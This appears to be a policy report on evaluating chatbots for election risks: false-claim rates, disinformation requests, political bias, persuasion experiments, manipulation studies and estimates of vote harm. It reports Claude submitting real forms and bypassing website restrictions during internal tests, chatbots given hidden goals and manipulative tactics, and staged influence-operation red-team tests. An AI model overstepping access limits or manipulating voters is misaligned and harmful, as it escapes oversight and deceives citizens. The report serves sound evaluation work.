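NewsGuard tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are already spreading. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots did so 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% in January 2026, when 11 chatbots were tested on ten false claims.

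The rise in false answers between 2024 and 2025 is smaller when refusals are excluded. Chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024 and none a year later, according to a NewsGuard summary in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). Among the prompts they did answer, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%. If all the answers not counted as false were sound, the share of prompts that got a good answer also rose, from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to developers letting chatbots answer more questions and search the web. Developers should publish their refusal rates alongside their error rates.

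The scores for individual chatbots are less reliable than the averages. The news site The Decoder lists failure rates of 10% for Claude and 16.67% for Gemini in August 2025, which would match three and five failures in 30 answers each. With samples that small, the 95% intervals would run from about 2% to 27% for Claude and from 6% to 35% for Gemini, so the test could not show which chatbot was better. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sources, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem.

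### Requests for disinformation and fake images

Compliance tests measure whether a model helps someone who wants to deceive voters. In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tried 40 prompts on each of four image generators and got misleading election images in 41% of the tests. Most of the later studies described here examine text, so they do not show whether image generators have improved.

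The developer in the example would have to run its own image test. It could ask the model for pictures of a candidate taking cash, a celebrity in a party shirt and an official burning ballots, first openly and then under a pretext such as making a short film. Graders would record whether the model produced a picture, whether the person was recognisable and whether the picture could pass for a photograph. They should not count a cartoon of a candidate taking cash as a forgery.

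Anthropic tested text responses with 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to generate misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as help with campaign material. The legitimate requests show whether a model passes by refusing too much, which makes it less useful. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or all but one of 600 requests. Because only 300 requests were harmful, even a perfect score is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1% on such requests.

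The models did worse in longer conversations. When Anthropic simulated influence operations in which the user worked towards the goal step by step, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. A developer that published only single-request results would therefore have reported almost no failures, even though a patient user could succeed in 6% to 10% of attempts.

Anthropic then tested whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign without a person prompting each step. With safeguards and safety training in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, Opus 4.7 and a more capable model, Mythos Preview, completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. These results support the recommendation in the EU's Code of Practice to test a version with few safeguards where appropriate,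 because testing only the safeguarded models would not have revealed what they could do without those protections.

### Even-handedness between political sides

A common way to test for political bias is to make the same request from opposing sides. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated version, which used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, according to the news site AINews. A Claude model graded the answers on equal treatment, acknowledgement of opposing views, and refusals. Fortune (2025) reports equal-treatment scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

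Forum AI's results appear to contradict these findings. Almost a quarter of the answers in its study failed on neutrality. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's leaned right four times as often as left. These ratios describe only the failures, so they do not show how often each chatbot was biased.

The two studies also define bias differently. Anthropic compared the two answers in a pair, whereas Forum AI looked for a political lean in each answer. Forum AI's prompts about voter ID laws show how this affects the result. ChatGPT agreed with the claim that the laws protect democracy in one prompt and with the claim that they threaten it in the other. It treated the two sides alike, but each answer took the side given in the prompt. Grok took the right-wing position both times, while Claude and Gemini discussed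 both claims without endorsing either.

A developer should therefore report equal treatment and political lean separately. It should also exclude questions with a factual answer, because a model that gives equal weight to a true account of a vote count and a false one is balanced but wrong. Outsiders should repeat the test with their own graders, especially when a company has used its own model to grade its competitors' models. Anthropic made this easier by publishing its method and prompts.

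### An open test for the Code of Practice

In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built a public scoreboard for the four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must always assess. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

A model's training data may include public test questions, so the original wording does not count towards the score. The software rewords each item in several ways and also places it in a realistic work setting, with documents and earlier messages. It then grades each answer. Scoreboard users can choose the average score across these versions or the worst case, which uses the model's lowest score on each item.

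Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash both average about 72 out of 100, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 49, respectively. The worst case is the better guide to deliberate misuse, because a propagandist whose request fails can reword it and try again.

The scoreboard converts scores into 15 grades from F− to A+. Judging by the published results, the bands are equally wide, at about 6.7 points each, so 59.8 is a C+ and 60.2 is a B−. Users can lower the scores of more capable models, on the view that the same bad behaviour is more dangerous in a stronger model. The formula is s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w, where s is the safety score, c is a measure of capability and w is the weight the user gives to capability. If s is 80 and c is 60, a model with the same answers gets an A− when w is 0 and a C+ when w is 0.5.

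The scoreboard's harmful manipulation score is the average of 11 tests. They include requests for harmful political content, attempts to get the model to persuade people unethically, attitudes to autocratic leaders, falsely attributed quotations and revisionist history. None checks whether a model gives correct voting information, and none compares how it treats rival parties. Anthropic (59.8) and OpenAI (55.4) scored highest on manipulation in the worst-case view, and both received a C+.

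As with China's pass marks, an average can hide a failure on the test that matters most for elections. OpenAI's models scored 95.4 on the test of requests for harmful social and political content, and Mistral's scored 24.6. If OpenAI's score on that test fell to 24.6, its manipulation grade would drop only one step, to a C. An authority reviewing such evidence should ask for the score on each test. Emmerson and colleagues say the scoreboard does not measure legal compliance, and only 10 of the 21 people who tried it said they understood what a score does not represent.

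### Facts and search results that change

A correct answer can become wrong after the test. The broadcasters' study included the question "Who is the Pope?", and an assistant tested by Radio France named Francis weeks after Leo XIV had succeeded him, according to Radiodays Europe. Election answers can also become outdated if a court extends a registration deadline or a candidate withdraws. The developer should recheck its answer key on the day of each test and repeat the test whenever the rules change.

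Search creates a similar problem even when the facts stay the same. Around 2 February 2026, partway through States United's study, Google began replacing written answers to election questions with lists of links. The share of answers mentioning an official state election site fell from 55.6% to zero. The pages a chatbot finds can change too. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of 168 election answers, 48.2% of which cited partisan sites posing as local news. Someone could launch such a site after the developer finishes testing.

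A chatbot's answers about elections can change after release because the model or the web pages it retrieves have changed. A developer can limit this problem by saving the retrieved pages, so that others can tell which caused the change, but cannot solve it before release. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, and Chara Podimata of MIT, quoted by Fortune (2025), wants large studies of chatbots' answers at every US election.

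### Single questions and real conversations

Most accuracy tests use a single question, whereas real users argue, add details and ask again. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the US broadcaster NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates. According to Bot Mutiny, four of the five chatbots in NPR's test listed people to vote for when pushed. A single-question test could have missed this.

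Context can make a model behave better or worse. In the tests by Emmerson and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 69 on reworded questions and 52 in realistic work settings, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 87 to 93. A developer therefore has to test both single questions and conversations, because it can't estimate the result for conversations by subtracting a few points from the result for single questions. Finding out whether a long conversation changes a voter's mind requires experiments with people.

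### Errors and disagreements in grading

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so developers use other models as graders. Forum AI adjusted its automated graders until they agreed with its experts 86% of the time. Even at that rate, grading errors can outnumber real failures when the tested model rarely fails.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are bad. An automated grader catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the 980 good answers. It flags 65 answers in total, so the measured failure rate is 6.5% instead of 2%, and three-quarters of the flagged answers are fine. People can remove the false alarms by checking the flagged answers, but they will find the four missed failures only if they also check a sample of the rest. Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If the grader catches 80% of bad answers, reporting no failures in 1,000 trials would still be consistent with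 nearly 16,000 bad answers over the six weeks.

A second automated grader won't catch mistakes that the first one also makes. Emmerson and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For manipulation, kappa was 0.84 between their two AI graders, but only 0.66 and 0.71 when each was compared with people. The comparisons with people used about 50 answers, so those two figures are rough.

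The human graders did not fully agree either, scoring 0.79 with each other. They may have different ideas of what counts as misleading, particularly when a statement is true but leaves something out. A narrower question, such as "Could a voter who follows this answer lose their vote?", is easier to settle than "Is this answer misleading?" Where graders still disagree, the developer should report the failure rate under both readings. If one grader finds 12 bad answers and the other finds 30, publishing only the average of 21 would hide their disagreement.

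Rewording a test question can also change what it measures. In one small check, a human reviewer compared 16 reworded items on manipulation with the originals and found that only half still tested the same harm. A model may therefore pass a reworded item only because the request has become less harmful.

### Testing agents away from live websites

An agent can do real damage during a test because it can take actions as well as answer questions. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

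During an election test, an agent asked to check a voter's registration might submit a change of address to the real electoral authority, and one asked to run a propaganda campaign might open real accounts and post to real voters. Testers should give the agent copies of the websites, invented voters and a closed social network, and block outside connections at the network level. Telling the agent to stay within the test is not enough, because that relies on the behaviour the testers are trying to measure.

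A closed test can show whether the agent accepts the task, how many steps it completes and where it needs a person's help, but not whether real platforms would detect the accounts. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises the websites as copies.

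## Testing how far a model changes people's political views

Grading a chatbot's answers can show whether it argues for one side, but only an experiment with people can show whether its arguments convince anyone. In several large experiments since 2024, a conversation of about ten minutes noticeably shifted political opinions, and newer chatbots were more persuasive than campaign adverts and trained human persuaders. These results alone don't show how dangerous a model is, because honest, well-informed arguments also change minds.

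### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose the developer in the earlier example wants to know how well its chatbot can turn people against a proposed rent cap. It recruits 1,000 adults, asks them to rate their support for the cap from 0 to 100, and splits them into two groups at random. One group talks to the chatbot, which has instructions to argue against the cap, while the other talks to it about cooking. Afterwards, everyone rates their support again.

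The cooking group is the comparison condition, which shows how much people's answers change between the two questions for reasons unrelated to the argument. If average support falls from 60 to 50 in the first group and from 60 to 59 in the cooking group, the chatbot's effect is 9 percentage points. Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss rents with a chatbot may be easier to persuade than people who don't.

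If final answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's first answers, a test with 500 people in each group has a 95% margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a 9-point effect but not to distinguish two models whose effects differ by one point. About 3,000 people in each group would reduce the margin to one point.

Researchers contact the participants again weeks later to see how much of the change remains. This is hard to fit in before a release, because a one-month follow-up alone takes longer than the 20 business days in the Code of Practice's example. A developer would have to start early, with a version close to the final one, or publish the follow-up results after release.

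### Points on a scale and votes

A 9-point effect is an average, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. If average support for a candidate among 100 people rises by 10 points, all of them may have gone from 20 to 30, so that nobody crossed the midpoint of 50, or from 45 to 55, so that everybody did. Or 20 of them may have jumped from 25 to 75 while the other 80 stayed where they were. A developer should therefore publish the full spread of answers. Some researchers instead report the change in the share of people who support a policy, which isn't directly comparable with an average shift on a scale.

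A chatbot's effect on people's opinions can also differ from its effect on their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which chatbots tried to get people to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, people who had the persuasive conversation were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had a neutral one. But the instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Telling the chatbot to focus on information about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective instruction for getting signatures.

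A developer that measures only opinions could therefore misjudge which version of its model is best at getting people to act. Signing a petition is also easier than voting, and estimating votes from any of these figures requires further assumptions about turnout and about who will talk to the chatbot.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study so far. Its experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, those who talked to the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved 11.8 points towards the position it argued for. GPT-4.5 moved people by 10.5 points, xAI's Grok 3 by 9.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 8.6.

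Model size mattered less than many people had feared. A tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points to the shift in participants' views, and giving the model personal information about the participant added about 0.4. Instructions mattered more. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

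Extra training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A developer that publishes its model's weights should therefore not treat its own test result as the upper limit of the model's persuasiveness, because others can add this kind of selection later at modest cost.

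As the models became more persuasive, they tended to become less accurate. Overall, the automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions. In the combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

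But the falsehoods do not seem to have caused the persuasion. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts gets more of them wrong.

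A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

### Candidates in real campaigns

Many people have no settled opinion about a given policy, so their views on it may be easier to change than their choice of candidate. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion about candidates during three national campaigns, randomly assigning people to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

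The effects differed greatly between countries. In a US test with about 2,300 participants before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters only about 1.5 points towards Trump. In the 2025 elections in Canada (about 1,500 participants) and Poland (about 2,100), the chatbots moved supporters of the other side by around 10 points. One plausible reason for the difference is that Americans already had settled opinions of Trump.

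According to reading notes on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later, and a fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics.

Facts mattered here too, as a model became much less persuasive when the researchers told it not to use any, according to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. A developer should therefore check accuracy separately for each candidate.

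Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in an ordinary campaign is uncertain. It could be smaller, since few voters will sit through a political argument without being paid. It could also be larger if voters don't realise that the chatbot is trying to persuade them.

### Newer models and a failed replication

Two teams have since tested newer models. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders, in experiments with 6,923 participants. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. The models were still more persuasive on average than every group of people. When the researchers pooled the models' results, no individual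 persuader clearly beat them.

Much of the chatbots' advantage over human persuaders had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A chatbot that talks to voters in spring may therefore have little effect on their views by an autumn election, unless it talks to them repeatedly, which these experiments did not test.

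In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on immigration and the minimum wage in two experiments with 19,145 people. They confirmed that newer models are persuasive, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. Instructing the models to use information, which had worked so well in 2025, made no overall difference. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect on the share of people who took the chatbot's side, from 20.4 points to 11.0.

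The studies used different models and different issues, and either difference could explain why their results conflict. The evidence on why chatbots persuade is also mixed. In the experiments with debaters, the number of checkable claims each type of persuader made per conversation correlated closely with how persuasive it was. In the American conversations, citing sources and numbers had almost no association with changes of opinion, but suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had a strong one. Both findings are correlations, so neither establishes why people changed their minds.

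Developers should test a model with several instructions and report the strongest result. Testing GPT-5 only with the instruction that had worked best on earlier models would have missed almost half of its effect.

### Choosing the comparison

The size of an effect depends on what researchers compare the chatbot with. The 2026 experiments with debaters show this well because they compared the same kind of conversation with several alternatives.

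| Comparison | Chatbot's extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A chat about a non-political topic | About 13 |
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |
| Coached debaters, with the chatbot limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |
| A non-political chat, five to ten months later | 1.9 |

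A campaign group could accurately report that chatbots shift political opinions by 13 points, while the developer could report, also accurately, that its chatbot shifts them 4 points more than a good debater does, or no more if it is limited to a debater's writing speed. The last comparison is the least useful for judging risk because a propagandist has no reason to slow the chatbot down.

Comparing a model's conversation with a written message is a less demanding test than comparing it with a person. In the 2025 British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, a difference of 2.9 points. A model that writes propaganda no better than a competent human would look harmless if tested only on written messages, but could be far more persuasive in conversation.

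A chatbot's effect can be compared with that of campaign adverts, which parties already pay for. Chen, Kalla and Le found that chatbots increased support for letting immigrants without legal status pay lower college fees by 20.3 points, while a campaign video increased it by 13.5. An earlier study by a team that included all three researchers found no significant difference between a chatbot and human-made material, but it used an older model. Exposure was not equal in either comparison, because the video lasted less than a minute and the typical conversation ran to seven exchanges. An advert can also reach people who would never start a conversation about immigration.

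An older model is the most convenient comparison for a developer, and the easiest to misuse. If a new model were as persuasive as the March 2025 GPT-4o, the difference would be zero, even though both could move opinions by nearly 12 points. Under the Code of Practice's "similarly safe or safer" exception, the choice of comparison could decide whether outsiders test the new model.

A developer should always compare the chatbot with a neutral conversation, because that gives a figure other researchers can reuse. It should also compare the chatbot with whatever it would replace. A party that already employs canvassers would gain about 6 points per conversation by switching to the chatbot. A foreign agency with no fluent speakers might otherwise have had no conversations with voters, so its gain would be closer to 13 points.

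### Simulated voters

Developers may prefer to replace the participants with software. The better reasons for doing so are speed and the difficulty of recruiting enough people in every language. Saving money is a weak reason for a large company, because 1,000 people for 20 minutes each would cost about £4,000 before platform fees, at the roughly £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid in 2026.

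The most direct substitute for human participants is a second model that plays the voter. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this approach person by person in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, showed them comments from Reddit and asked again. They then had six models play each participant, using that person's demographic details and answers to a personality survey.

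When the models also had the person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias, but their individual predictions were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 steps on a five-step scale. Without the starting opinion, all six failed. The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts, and the models could not predict which comments people would find convincing. That last failure matters most here because the purpose of a persuasion test is to find out which arguments work.

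Some evidence supports using models to simulate people in experiments. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of effects across many social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. It also reports blind spots on sensitive subjects such as gender and ethnicity. In the survey research reviewed in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models likewise reproduced some national averages but misrepresented differences between groups. A developer could reasonably use simulated voters to choose which five of 50 instructions to test on people, but not to show that its chatbot has little effect on a group such as first-time voters from a minority.

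### Automated judges

Another substitute is a model that judges whether an argument would change someone's mind. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. In each pair, the original poster had credited only one reply with changing their view. The models' judgements were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

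Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's mistakes were mostly accepting arguments that had failed with people, while GLM-4.7's were mostly rejecting arguments that had worked. A developer could therefore make the same chatbot look more or less persuasive by choosing one judge over the other. Averaging several judges would not solve the problem, because the models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with people.

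Two other results are more encouraging. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) also used real changes of view as its standard and found that a judge's scores separated successful arguments from unsuccessful ones well. The difference may be partly because that judge gave scores, whereas Chen, Chen and Li mainly asked a model playing the original poster for a yes or no. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of human raters 72% of the time about which of two arguments was more persuasive, while individual raters agreed with each other only 56% of the time. But those people were rating arguments, and a reader may find an argument persuasive without changing their own opinion.

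### Tests of whether a model tries

The third substitute is to measure whether a model tries to persuade. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), an automated evaluator scores each of a model's messages 1 if it contains any attempt to persuade and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of whether the other side's opinion changes. This is a good way to test whether a model will argue for a harmful position on request, but it doesn't estimate how many people would believe the argument.

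A persuasion test can give a misleading score if it doesn't separate a model's willingness to persuade from its ability. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published automated tests on the same 15 models. In one, the models had to argue for a false claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its answers, which lowered its score. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Its low score reflected its safeguards, and someone who got past them would have had an unusually persuasive model.

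The nine tests often produced different rankings of the models' persuasiveness. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, the average agreement between the eight reliable tests was 0.25, and it was 0.00 among the five most advanced models. Seven different models came first in at least one test, so a developer free to choose the test could probably find one in which its model did not look especially persuasive.

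None of these substitutes can yet replace an experiment with people. They are most useful for narrowing down what to test and for repeating a check after a small update. Before relying on one, a developer should run it alongside a human experiment on the same model and publish how closely the results agree.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Suppose two chatbots each move voters 8 points against a rent cap, using 20 factual claims per conversation. One makes a single false claim and the other makes seven. A test that measures only the change in opinion would give them the same score. A developer that tried to reduce this score might make its chatbot bad at explaining policies.

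Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to measure manipulation separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that people are free to weigh, and manipulation as deliberately getting around a person's ability to reason. The paper counts manipulation as a harm even when it fails, and any damaging change in beliefs or behaviour as a separate harm.

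Nine studies covering public policy, finance and health tested Gemini 3 Pro on a total of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. A third of participants read one-sided information cards. Another third talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal and was told to use manipulative tactics, such as false promises or appeals to guilt. The rest talked to a chatbot that had the same kind of hidden goal but was given no such tactics and was told not to deceive.

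In the policy studies, the first chatbot used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies and the second in 8.8%. Both changed more minds than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of opinion, and attacks on an out-group with larger ones. How often each chatbot used manipulative tactics therefore would not have predicted which one changed opinions more, or vice versa.

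Results in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a British result is weak evidence about Indian voters. Replacing participants with simulated ones raised the rate of manipulative tactics, which is another reason not to rely on simulation alone. The study covers only one model, tested by the company that built it, but the researchers published their protocols so that others can repeat the work.

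### Three possible criteria

Deception is the easiest sign of manipulation to test, because fact-checkers can count false claims. But such a count includes honest mistakes and omits true statements that mislead. In the 2026 experiments with debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could rarely tell when a persuader was making things up. Removing falsehoods would leave voters better informed, but it might not make the chatbot less persuasive.

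A second criterion is hidden identity, where the voter doesn't know that they are talking to a machine or who is behind it. Testers can easily check whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI when asked. But disclosure may do little to reduce the effect. Participants in the candidate experiments knew they were talking to a persuasive AI and their views still shifted, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. The main argument for disclosure is that people are entitled to know. Hiding who sponsors a chatbot probably matters more than hiding that it is an AI, and a test of the model cannot reveal who will pay for the conversation.

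The third criterion is exploiting vulnerability, for instance by frightening an anxious person or pressuring a lonely one. The AI Act already bans some systems that do this, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This criterion is hard to test because ordinary politics also appeals to emotion. A warning that a neglected dam may burst is frightening but may be true. A tester would have to judge whether the fear is proportionate to the evidence, and supporters of different parties would disagree about that. It is also hard to justify recruiting vulnerable people to find out whether a chatbot can exploit them, and the DeepMind studies left that question to future research.

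A developer should report the change in opinion, the share of false claims and the rate of manipulative tactics separately, because each criterion misses something. Combining them into a single "manipulation score" would require the developer to decide how many false claims are as bad as one appeal to guilt, and there is no agreed way to do that.

### Experiments on voters near an election

The most realistic time to test political persuasion is during a campaign, which is also when a test could do the most harm. Lin and colleagues ran their American experiment in the weeks before the presidential election. Having chatbots argue for each candidate reduces the risk, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out. The pro-Harris chatbot was more effective, so the shifts did not fully cancel, but an experiment with about 2,300 people could hardly affect an election with more than 150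 million voters.

Testing needs more care when the election is smaller. If the developer in the example tested 3,000 people and 1% of them changed their vote in the same direction, 30 votes would change. That would almost certainly make no difference in a country of 10 million voters, but it could decide a closely fought council seat. The developer should therefore recruit nationally and limit the number of participants from any one district.

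Consent is harder to arrange, because people who know exactly what the chatbot is trying to do may resist it, making the test less realistic. The DeepMind researchers therefore hid the chatbot's goal and invented charities for people to donate to. They worked under an ethics committee chaired by independent academics, and explained the deception afterwards with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. Yale University's committee judged the American experiments on immigration and wages to be exempt, so a developer can't assume every committee will ask for the same precautions.

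Explaining the experiment to participants afterwards may not undo its effects. In the experiments with debaters, an unrestricted chatbot made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the claims differed each time. After 1,000 such conversations, a developer would have to check about 37,000 claims before it could tell each participant what was false. It would need an automated fact-checker, and would have to run it the same day if the vote were soon. Some effects can't be reversed, such as the signatures people added to real petitions after talking to a chatbot.

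The developer could avoid most of these problems by testing persuasion on an issue that is not on the ballot, waiting until the polls close or recruiting in a country with no election coming. Each option makes the result a weaker guide to the election in question, as the gap between the American and Polish results suggests. For a release six weeks before a vote, the best compromise is probably to test persuasion on a policy that no party is campaigning on. Testing persuasion about the candidates would need a stronger justification, such as evidence that somebody is already using similar chatbots to campaign for them.

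## Estimating harm to an election from test results

A persuasion score or an error rate describes what a model does in a test. Harm to an election also depends on how many voters the output reaches, whether it still affects them on polling day, and whether something else would have affected them the same way. A developer can combine these into an estimate before release, but has to assume some of the numbers.

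### From a score to a number of votes

In one test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a model tries to talk a voter, played by another AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini, into supporting or opposing a proposal. Nearly all the models tested succeeded more than half the time. Even if o4-mini behaved exactly like a person, the harm to an election would also depend on how many undecided voters had such conversations.

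An estimate of harm has to include the missing numbers:

*votes changed = voters × share reached × change in vote choice × share of the effect lasting to polling day × share that would not have happened anyway*

Suppose the chatbot from the earlier example is released six weeks before an election with 10 million voters, and 5% of them (500,000 people) have a conversation in which it argues for one candidate. If support for that candidate among them rises by 3 percentage points, the candidate gains 15,000 supporters. If a third of the effect lasts until polling day, that becomes 5,000 votes. If half of those changes would have happened anyway, the chatbot is responsible for 2,500 votes.

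| Factor | Value in the example | What the developer can learn before release |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 10 million | Past turnout gives a close figure |
| Share reached | 5% | Very little, because it depends on what other people do after release |
| Change in vote choice | 3 points | An experiment gives a figure for volunteers |
| Share lasting to polling day | One third | A follow-up survey gives a figure, if there is time for one |
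| Share that would not have happened anyway | Half | A comparison with existing tools gives part of the answer |

An effect measured in an experiment probably needs to be reduced, because volunteers pay more attention than most voters. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as a YouTube advert that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. If the same reduction applied to the chatbot's 3-point effect, the estimate would fall from 2,500 votes to 350, with a range of 25 to 1,500. But the experts were judging adverts, and the right reduction for a conversation could be quite different.

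A similar calculation works for wrong answers about voting. At a failure rate of 2%, the chatbot would give about 84,000 bad answers in six weeks. Suppose each goes to a different person and one in ten contains an error that could make that person lose their vote. If one in five of the people who receive such an error act on it without checking, and half of those would have got it right without the chatbot, 840 people would lose their vote because of the chatbot. The developer can measure the failure rate and grade how serious the errors are, but it has to guess how many voters check.

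### The share reached

Changing only the share reached, and keeping every other number the same, moves the persuasion estimate from 50 votes to 10,000.

| Share reached | People | How it might happen | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | A campaign group pays people to talk to the chatbot | 50 |
| 0.9% | 88,000 | Every voter sees an advert for the chatbot, and a few respond | 440 |
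| 5% | 500,000 | A quarter of the 2 million expected users hear its arguments for one candidate | 2,500 |
| 20% | 2 million | All the expected users hear them | 10,000 |

The chatbot is equally persuasive in every row, so a persuasion test would give the same score for all of them. No pre-release test can show which row is right, because the model doesn't have an audience yet.

The response rate in the second row comes from Chen and colleagues, who paid for adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. One advert offered a dollar for taking part. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. The researchers concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat of mass persuasion, mainly because so few people would start such a conversation. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

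They also estimated that a chatbot cost $48 to $74 for each vote gained, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. This comparison is weaker than the finding about reach because it assumes that an advert keeps only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, the lowest of the experts' answers, while a chatbot keeps all of its effect. With the experts' median of 14%, the advert would cost about $7 per vote. Also, a "vote" in both figures is a change of opinion about a policy on college fees, not a change in how someone votes.

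Reach can grow very quickly after release. US campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Although spending doesn't measure audience size, a developer that had used 2024 spending to predict the audience for political video would have been badly wrong. Campaigns also experimented with AI text messaging, sometimes to persuade voters (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*). Voters receive texts without having to look for a chatbot, which removes part of the obstacle that limited the Meta adverts.

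A developer should therefore publish the whole range, because a single word like "moderate", which the Code of Practice allows, could describe either end of the table. The developer should also name the events that would raise the estimate, such as a party building its canvassing app on the model.

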